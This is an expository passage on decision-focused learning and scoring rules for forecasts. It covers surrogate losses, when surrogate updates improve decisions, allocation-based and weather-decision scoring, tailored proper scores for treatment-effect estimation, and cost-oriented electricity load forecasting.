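LANCER solves the true problem for every case in every round, even where the surrogate is already accurate. Signorelli and Lombardi (2025), in *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates*, run the solver during training only when the surrogate is uncertain. They fit a separate Gaussian process to each training case. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that interpolates between known values and gives each estimate a standard deviation, which is usually larger farther from those values.

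Before training, the method solves the decision problem for a range of sample predictions to give each surrogate some initial data. During training, if the surrogate's standard deviation for a prediction is below a threshold, the method uses the surrogate's estimate as the loss. Otherwise, it changes the prediction slightly at random, solves the true problem, adds the result to the surrogate's data, and uses a slower fallback that estimates the direction of improvement from such random trials.

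Signorelli and Lombardi fit the average regret over small random changes to the prediction, because an exact copy of the regret would be flat almost everywhere. More smoothing gives clearer gradients but can move the lowest point.

The experiments measured regret (lower is better) on three knapsack problems and a covering problem. In the covering problem, a solver chooses which sets of items to buy in order to meet uncertain demand. Some decisions turned out to violate a constraint, and repairing them incurred a penalty.

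| Training method | Knapsack, unknown weights | Knapsack, unknown values | Knapsack, unknown capacity | Covering | Solver runs per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | 1.78 | 128.6 | 7.77 | 3.06 | – |
| Fallback method alone | 1.40 | 35.4 | 4.30 | 1.05 | 143 to 359 |
| Gaussian-process surrogates | 1.04 | 75.1 | 3.45 | 1.18 | 30 to 42 |
| LANCER | 4.85 | 545.1 | 7.20 | 3.87 | 31 to 43 |

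The surrogates cut the number of solver runs by a factor of about 5 to 12. Their regret was lower than the fallback's on two problems, about the same on the covering problem, and more than twice as high on the knapsack problem with unknown values. On that knapsack problem, a loss designed for linear objectives had a regret of 13.8, much lower than either.

The surrogates help most when training time is limited. On a covering problem with 1,000 sets and a 15-minute limit, training with them finished in 818 seconds with a regret of 1.51, while the fallback method ran out of time with a regret of 3.54.

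LANCER did worse than ordinary training on three of the four problems, even though it refits its learned loss in every round. This contrasts with its results in the original study. Signorelli and Lombardi think LANCER's network often failed to approximate the true loss. They used the network design from the original study, so tuning it for these problems might have helped.

The surrogate's standard deviation was also an unreliable guide to its accuracy. When Signorelli and Lombardi lowered the threshold from 1.0 to 0.01 on the covering problem, regret rose from 1.18 to 5.69, even though solver runs rose from 31 to 54 per case. The stricter threshold should have improved decisions, because the method then relies on the true problem more often, but they suspect that the surrogates created false low points where training got stuck. The standard deviation depends on how far a prediction is from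 known values and how smooth the surrogate assumes the loss to be. If the true loss jumps between two known values, the standard deviation can be small even where the surrogate's prediction is wrong.

A K-bin score can give a similar warning. If a new forecast has bin terms a, the variance of its score due to noise in the fitted weights is roughly

σ² aᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹a,

where A is the table of bin terms in the records and σ² is the noise variance. A large value means that the forecast is unlike the recorded ones, so the evaluator should run the decision process for it before training continues. The formula ignores the non-negative constraint and assumes that the function family is right, so a small value does not prove that the score is accurate.

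### When a lower score means better decisions

Shen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Updates Improve Decisions?*, asks when a single training step that lowers a surrogate loss also lowers the decision loss. Let g_S be the gradient of the average surrogate loss with respect to the model's parameters, and g_D the gradient of the expected decision loss. A training step subtracts ηg from the parameters, where g is the gradient from one training example and η is the step size. If the step lowers the surrogate loss by Λ and the decision loss by U, then for any c ≥ 0,

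|U − cΛ| ≤ η ‖g_D − c g_S‖ ‖g‖ + ½ η² (β_D + cβ_S) ‖g‖².

The number c converts units of the surrogate loss into units of decision loss. The first term on the right measures how much the two gradients differ after this conversion. The second term comes from curvature, and β_D and β_S limit how fast each gradient can change. The decision loss must fall if cΛ exceeds the right-hand side. Summing the terms gives a similar condition for a series of steps.

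Shen also proves that the two gradients must point in exactly the same direction for every small step that lowers the surrogate loss to lower the decision loss too. For example, suppose that lowering a model's first parameter by 1 reduces both losses by 1, while lowering its second by 1 reduces only the decision loss, also by 1. Lowering the first by 1 and raising the second by 2 then reduces the surrogate loss by 1 but increases the decision loss by 1.

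The condition is easier to meet in ordinary training, where each step follows the full surrogate gradient g_S. A small enough step lowers the decision loss whenever the angle between g_S and the gradient of the decision loss is less than 90 degrees. This can hold early in training and fail later, as the model approaches the surrogate's minimum.

The theory assumes that both gradients change smoothly along the training path. The average decision loss may meet this condition even if the loss jumps in a single case. The theory also concerns true expected gradients, so it does not guarantee that an estimate from a limited sample will hold for later data.

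Shen's experiments do not involve forecasting. In the first, a program learned to move through a small grid by imitating demonstrations, some of which led to the wrong goal. As the share of bad demonstrations rose, the cosine of the angle between the gradients fell from 0.96 to −0.69. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and negative when the angle exceeds 90 degrees. In all 20 runs, Shen found a step that improved the imitation loss but made the program's results worse.

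The second experiment used a small language model on multiple-choice maths questions. With normal training data, the cosine between the gradients was 0.07, so they were almost unrelated. With deliberately corrupted answers, it was −0.61, and in all five runs a step that lowered the surrogate loss on separate data also worsened the model's answers. The first-order approximation became less reliable over longer paths. Higher-order effects were about a quarter as large as the first-order change after one step, but slightly larger than it after 50 steps.

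An evaluator who can run the decision process can check for this without computing gradients. She can hold out a few dozen cases from both fitting the score and training the model, then run the process on the model's forecasts for those cases before and after each round of training. If their average score keeps falling but their average decision loss starts to rise, she should stop training and refit the score using the model's current forecasts.

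## Deriving or simulating the score when the decision problem is known

An evaluator who knows the loss function for a decision and how to find the best option doesn't have to infer a score from past losses. She can run the decision process on each forecast and use the resulting loss as the score. If that is too slow, or too often gives different forecasters the same score, she may be able to derive a smooth score from the mathematics of the task, or simulate forecast errors and fit a scoring function to the losses they cause.

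### Scoring forecasts by the decisions they lead to

Gerding and colleagues score forecasts of medical need by how well they would have guided an official dividing K units of a resource among several places. Moving one unit from place A to place B raises expected unmet need by the probability that A would have used the unit, and lowers it by the probability that B will use the unit. The best division therefore gives every place the same chance of running short. The evaluator finds this division by searching for the quantile level at which the places' forecast quantiles add up to K, which is very fast to compute.

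The score is the unmet need that a perfectly informed official could have avoided. Suppose the forecasts for two places are exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4, and the actual needs turn out to be 1 and 10. With 5 units to divide, the official sends 1 and 4, which leaves 6 units of need unmet. No other division would have left less, so the score is 0. With 10 units, she sends 2 and 8, so the first place gets 1 more than it needs and the second gets 2 too few. Total need was 11, so 1 unit of unmet need was unavoidable and the score is 1.

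A separate CRPS for each place could not reproduce this score, whatever its weights, because the right amount for one place depends on the forecasts for all the others.

The ranking also depends on the supply. Scores tend to be highest when supply is close to total need, because a misdirected unit is then most likely to be needed elsewhere. In the forecasts for January 3, 2022, the model with the best interval score ranked third of ten for the allocation of 15,000 units, but seventh when Gerding and colleagues averaged scores over a wide range of supplies with equal weight. An evaluator should use the actual supply if it is known, and otherwise has to choose a range.

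Direct evaluation can also compare forecasts with rules that use no forecast. Over thirteen weeks, dividing the supply by population left an average avoidable need of 464 units. The only forecast that did better was an ensemble of many models, which left 389. This comparison is impossible with an accuracy score, because the population rule has no forecast to score.

Even a score built from decisions can be improper when forecasters report only part of their distribution. The forecasters submitted 23 quantiles for each state, but the allocation requires a full distribution, so Gerding and colleagues filled in the gaps with smooth curves. A forecaster who had a different curve in mind might have gotten a better allocation, by her own beliefs, if she had reported slightly different quantiles. Gerding and colleagues show that the score is improper if the procedure is chosen after the forecasts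 are submitted, but would have been proper if they had specified it in advance. Alternatively, forecasters could submit the allocations themselves.

### Frost, heat and wind power

Raeth and Ludwig applied direct evaluation to forecasts of Europe's 2021 weather. They compared IFS ENS, the European weather centre's physical model, with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. Each model produced 50 sample forecasts per case, up to 15 days ahead.

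In the frost task, a farmer decides whether to protect her crop. Unprotected plants die at or below a threshold temperature and are safe at 3°C or more above it, with costs changing linearly in between. Raeth and Ludwig varied the threshold from −4°C to 4°C and the cost of a missed frost relative to that of unnecessary protection. The heat task has the same structure, with thresholds from 30°C to 38°C. In the wind task, an operator promises one of ten amounts of power or switches the turbines off, and pays a penalty for any shortfall.

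For frost 15 days ahead, the two models had almost the same CRPS. But choosing the machine-learning model lowered the farmer's costs by up to 15% at low thresholds and raised them by up to 11% at higher ones. Growers of hardy plants should therefore use a different forecast from growers of delicate ones. For heat ten days ahead, the machine-learning model lowered costs by up to 9% at high thresholds, again with a similar CRPS. In the wind task, costs differed little between the two models. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the operator's decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, much as the CRPS does.

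Another weakness of the comparison, besides its invented costs, is that Raeth and Ludwig checked the physical model against the weather centre's own analysis but the machine-learning model against ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which it was trained. Some of the difference in costs could come from differences between these two records.

They also report a "cost gap", the absolute difference between the cost a forecast implies and the actual cost, averaged over cases. This is useful for budgeting but unsafe for ranking forecasters, because it can reward a dishonest forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that a killing frost has a 20% chance, and the farmer won't protect her crop at that probability. Leaving it unprotected costs her 5 if there is a frost and nothing otherwise. If the forecaster states 20%, the implied cost is 1 and the expected gap is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. If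 he states 0%, the implied cost is 0 and the expected gap is only 0.2 × 5 = 1. The farmer's decision and actual costs are the same either way, so scoring by decision cost would not reward the dishonest forecast.

When there are only two options, though, two forecasts produce different decision costs only on nights when they lead to different actions. If that happens on 5% of nights, a year provides only about 18 informative cases.

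### Matching the curvature of the downstream error

A smooth score can separate forecasts in every case. Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks*, derive one for yes-or-no events when a formula links errors in the probability to errors in the final result. The derivation has four steps:

1. Write d(p, q) for the harm to the final result when the true probability is p and the estimate is q. The harm is lowest at q = p.
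2. Find the curvature w(p), the second derivative of d with respect to q at q = p. For small errors, the harm is then about ½w(p)(q − p)².
3. Look for a proper score with the same curvature. Its penalty must change with q at the rate −w(q)(1 − q) if the event happens and w(q)q if it does not.
4. Integrate these two rates to get the penalties.

The result is strictly proper because the expected penalty changes with q at the rate

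−p w(q)(1 − q) + (1 − p) w(q)q = w(q)(q − p).

The slope of the expected penalty is negative when the forecast q is below p and positive when it is above, so the expected penalty is lowest at q = p. A constant curvature of 2 gives the Brier score, with a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The curvature equals the weight in Schervish's mixture of precaution decisions, so matching the curvature means choosing how much each cost level c counts.

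Plaud and colleagues apply the method to estimating a treatment's effect from records of patients who were not randomly assigned to treatment. A common estimator divides each treated patient's outcome by the estimated probability of treatment, and each untreated patient's outcome by the estimated probability of no treatment. A treated patient whose probability of treatment is 1% counts 100 times. If the model estimates 0.5% instead, she counts 200 times, so a small error in the probability can make the estimated effect badly wrong.

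They prove an upper limit on the estimator's mean squared error. The part that depends on the probabilities has the curvature

w(p) = 2/p² + 2/(1 − p)² + 2/p³ + 2/(1 − p)³.

This is about 42,000 times as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5. For the logarithmic score, which is usually used to train such models, the ratio is only about 25.

The next table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated effect after training on each score. The benchmarks use partly or wholly simulated data, so the true effect is known. The normalised estimator rescales the patients' weights, and the augmented estimator adds a model of the outcomes.

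| Benchmark | Plain estimator: log score | Tailored | Normalised: log score | Tailored | Augmented: log score | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and Schafer | 66.90 | 2.68 | 8.12 | 1.95 | 46.51 | 5.07 |
| Jobs | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| IHDP | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The tailored score brings a very large gain on the Kang and Schafer benchmark, a stress test with many probabilities near 0 or 1. On other benchmarks it mainly helps the plain estimator, and on IHDP it makes the other two estimators worse.

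A larger test covered 32 simulated set-ups with three estimators each. Plaud and colleagues write that the tailored score improved a neural network's results in 95 of the 96 comparisons, but their full table shows 83 improvements, nine declines and four ties. For boosted trees, both the text and the table show 62 improvements.

The comparisons also changed both the score and the function that turns a model's raw output into a probability. With the usual function, the sigmoid, the tailored score produced gradients as large as 10²⁴ and training failed, so Plaud and colleagues used a function that keeps the gradients small. A raw output of 10 becomes 0.99995 with the sigmoid but about 0.7 with the replacement. Keeping estimates away from 0 and 1 probably helps by itself, and the experiments don't separate this effect from that of the score.

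Plaud and colleagues used their score for training, but it would be awkward for comparing forecasters because rare failures dominate the average. Suppose an event has a 99% chance of happening, and an overconfident forecaster always states 99.9%. There is a 37% chance that the event happens in all 100 of 100 cases. If it does, the overconfident forecaster's average penalty is about −2,013, far better than the −208 of an honest forecaster who states 99%. The honest forecaster's expected penalty is much lower, at −106 compared with 8,007, but it may take many hundreds of cases for this to become clear.

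The method needs a harm that changes smoothly with the estimate, so it doesn't suit the frost decision, where a small error does no harm unless it moves the forecast across the threshold. The match is also only local, and Plaud and colleagues offer no guarantee for large errors. Applying the method to the seller would first require extending the derivation from yes-or-no events to distributions of demand.

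A simpler way to derive a score is to add a decision loss to an accuracy score. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) adds a fixed penalty to a classifier's Brier score whenever the class with the highest probability is wrong. The sum is strictly proper as long as a consistent rule breaks ties. With 13 classes, any penalty above 0.423 ensures that every correct classification scores better than every wrong one. The seller could likewise add a small multiple of the CRPS to her regret, which would distinguish between forecasts that lead to the same order.

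### Simulating forecast errors in a power system

When there is no usable formula but the decision process can run on a computer, an evaluator can generate her own cases. Zhang, Wang and Hug (2021), in *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting*, did this for forecasts of electricity demand. They used a standard test network with six generators and three battery systems:

1. They took the hourly demand of a typical day and generated 10,000 forecasts, with errors spread evenly between −10% and 10%.
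2. For each forecast, they planned the next day's generation at the lowest cost. They then simulated the day with the actual demand, in which the operator could adjust generators, use batteries or cut off some customers.
3. They subtracted the cost with a perfect forecast to get the extra cost due to the error.
4. They fitted a smooth curve to the extra cost as a function of the percentage error, replaced it with straight segments, and rounded the corners so that the loss had a gradient everywhere.

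They then trained a linear regression and a neural network on three years of real demand data and tested them on a fourth year. They tried a separate curve for each hour, one curve for all hours, and a cruder loss with two straight lines per hour. In the table, extra cost is a percentage of the cost with perfect forecasts, and error is the mean absolute percentage error.

| Training loss | Regression: extra cost | Regression: error | Network: extra cost | Network: error |
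|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 24.04 | 5.77 | 22.27 | 5.36 |
| Two lines per hour | 23.57 | 6.04 | 21.89 | 5.75 |
| One curve for all hours | 23.31 | 5.94 | 21.64 | 5.68 |
| Separate curve per hour | 21.59 | 5.89 | 19.21 | 5.49 |

The hourly curves cut the extra cost by 10% for the regression and 14% for the network, although the forecasts became slightly less accurate. The two simpler losses, one that varied by time of day but had a crude shape and one that had a good shape but ignored the time of day, saved only 2% to 3%. The time of day matters because the same error costs more in the late afternoon, when demand rises and spare capacity runs low, than in the morning.

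The simulations cover only the errors that the researchers chose. If the regression's errors were roughly normal, an average error of 5.8% implies that about one in six exceeded 10%. No simulated case covers errors that large, so the loss extends its last straight segment to them. The simulated cases also come from a typical day, though Zhang and colleagues note that a 3% error can cost different amounts on different days.

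Any mistakes in the simulator also carry over to the loss. If the test network makes emergency power too cheap, the fitted loss will penalise underforecasting too little. Zhang and colleagues calculated the savings with the same kind of simulation that produced the loss, so their test could not reveal this problem. Checking for it would require cost data from a real power system.

*Bridging AI and Energy Forecasting* (Wang, Von Krannichfeldt and colleagues, 2023) includes this type of loss in a forecasting toolkit, but only as an option, mixed with squared error. It reports that the loss's effectiveness depends heavily on the design of the neural network, which suggests that savings of 10% to 14% may not carry over to other models.

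A simulated loss for single-value forecasts can reward dishonest reports. In Zhang and colleagues' system, underforecasting costs more, so the models trained on the hourly curves forecast too high about 54% of the time. An evaluator who asked forecasters for their median and applied this loss would reward them for reporting a higher number. To score a whole distribution properly, she can find the value with the lowest expected loss under that distribution and apply the loss to that value.

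### Comparing the approaches

| | Decision loss itself | Curvature matching | Loss fitted to simulations | Score learned from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required knowledge | Costs and how to find the best decision | A smooth formula linking forecast errors to harm | A working model of the decision process | Total losses, without a formula |
| Data needed to build the score | None | None | Simulated errors and realistic conditions | Past forecasts, outcomes and losses |
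| Propriety | Proper, often not strictly | Strictly proper | Proper if applied to the best response | Proper if the function family is |
| Cost per evaluation | One run of the decision process | Almost none | Almost none after the simulations | Almost none after fitting |
| If prices change | Enter the new prices | Derive the score again | Run the simulations again | Collect new records, unless prices varied in the old ones |

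For the seller, direct evaluation is clearly best if her cost formula is right. If her price falls, she can enter the new price and rescore every past forecast the same day, but a learned score would need months of sales at that price.

But a formula can be wrong, for example because it omits costs that the recorded losses include. Suppose customers who find the shop sold out sometimes never return, so that a missing unit costs 30 instead of 15. The best quantile level is then 30/42, or 0.714, and the best order is 71.4 units. Under the old formula, forecast B, with its order of 55.6, would still score as well as the true distribution, although following B would cost her 53 more per period. Comparing the formula's losses with the recorded ones would reveal the mistake, because the recorded losses would be higher in every month with a shortage.

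### When learning from records is worthwhile

A seller who has records but no cost formula does not always need to learn a score. If she has recorded her orders as well as the forecasts, she can estimate a cost formula with only a few coefficients by regressing her losses on the units short and the units over, and on demand if the losses are raw. She can then find the best order for any forecast under the estimated costs and use the loss from that order as a proper score.

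This also avoids the problem of overridden forecasts, because the regression links each loss to the order she placed, not to the forecast. The regression still needs the true demand in months when she sold out, and enough months with shortages and enough with surpluses to estimate both costs.

There is more reason to learn a score directly when the decision is too complicated for such a regression. A hospital that uses a forecast of admissions to schedule hundreds of nurses may know what each month cost, including overtime and cancelled operations, but be unable to relate that cost to a few features of the schedule. A score that uses only the forecast and the outcome does not require a description of the schedule. It works only if the hospital chooses its schedules consistently and other influences on cost are modest.

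The other good reason to learn a score is that the decision process is slow. If each run takes an hour, evaluating 20 forecasters on 120 months takes 2,400 hours, or 100 days. Running the process on only 12 randomly chosen months would take ten days, but the averages would be much less precise. A learned score can be computed for all 120 months in seconds, but it may be wrong in ways that favour one forecaster.

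She can combine the two. For each forecaster, she averages the learned score over all 120 months, then adds the average difference between the actual loss and the score in the 12 months for which she ran the process. If she picks those months at random and doesn't use them to fit the score, the estimate is correct on average however bad the score is, and a better score makes it more precise. If the score accounts for three-quarters of the variance in a forecaster's losses, the sampling error is half as large as with the 12 runs alone, about what she would get by running the process on four times as many months.
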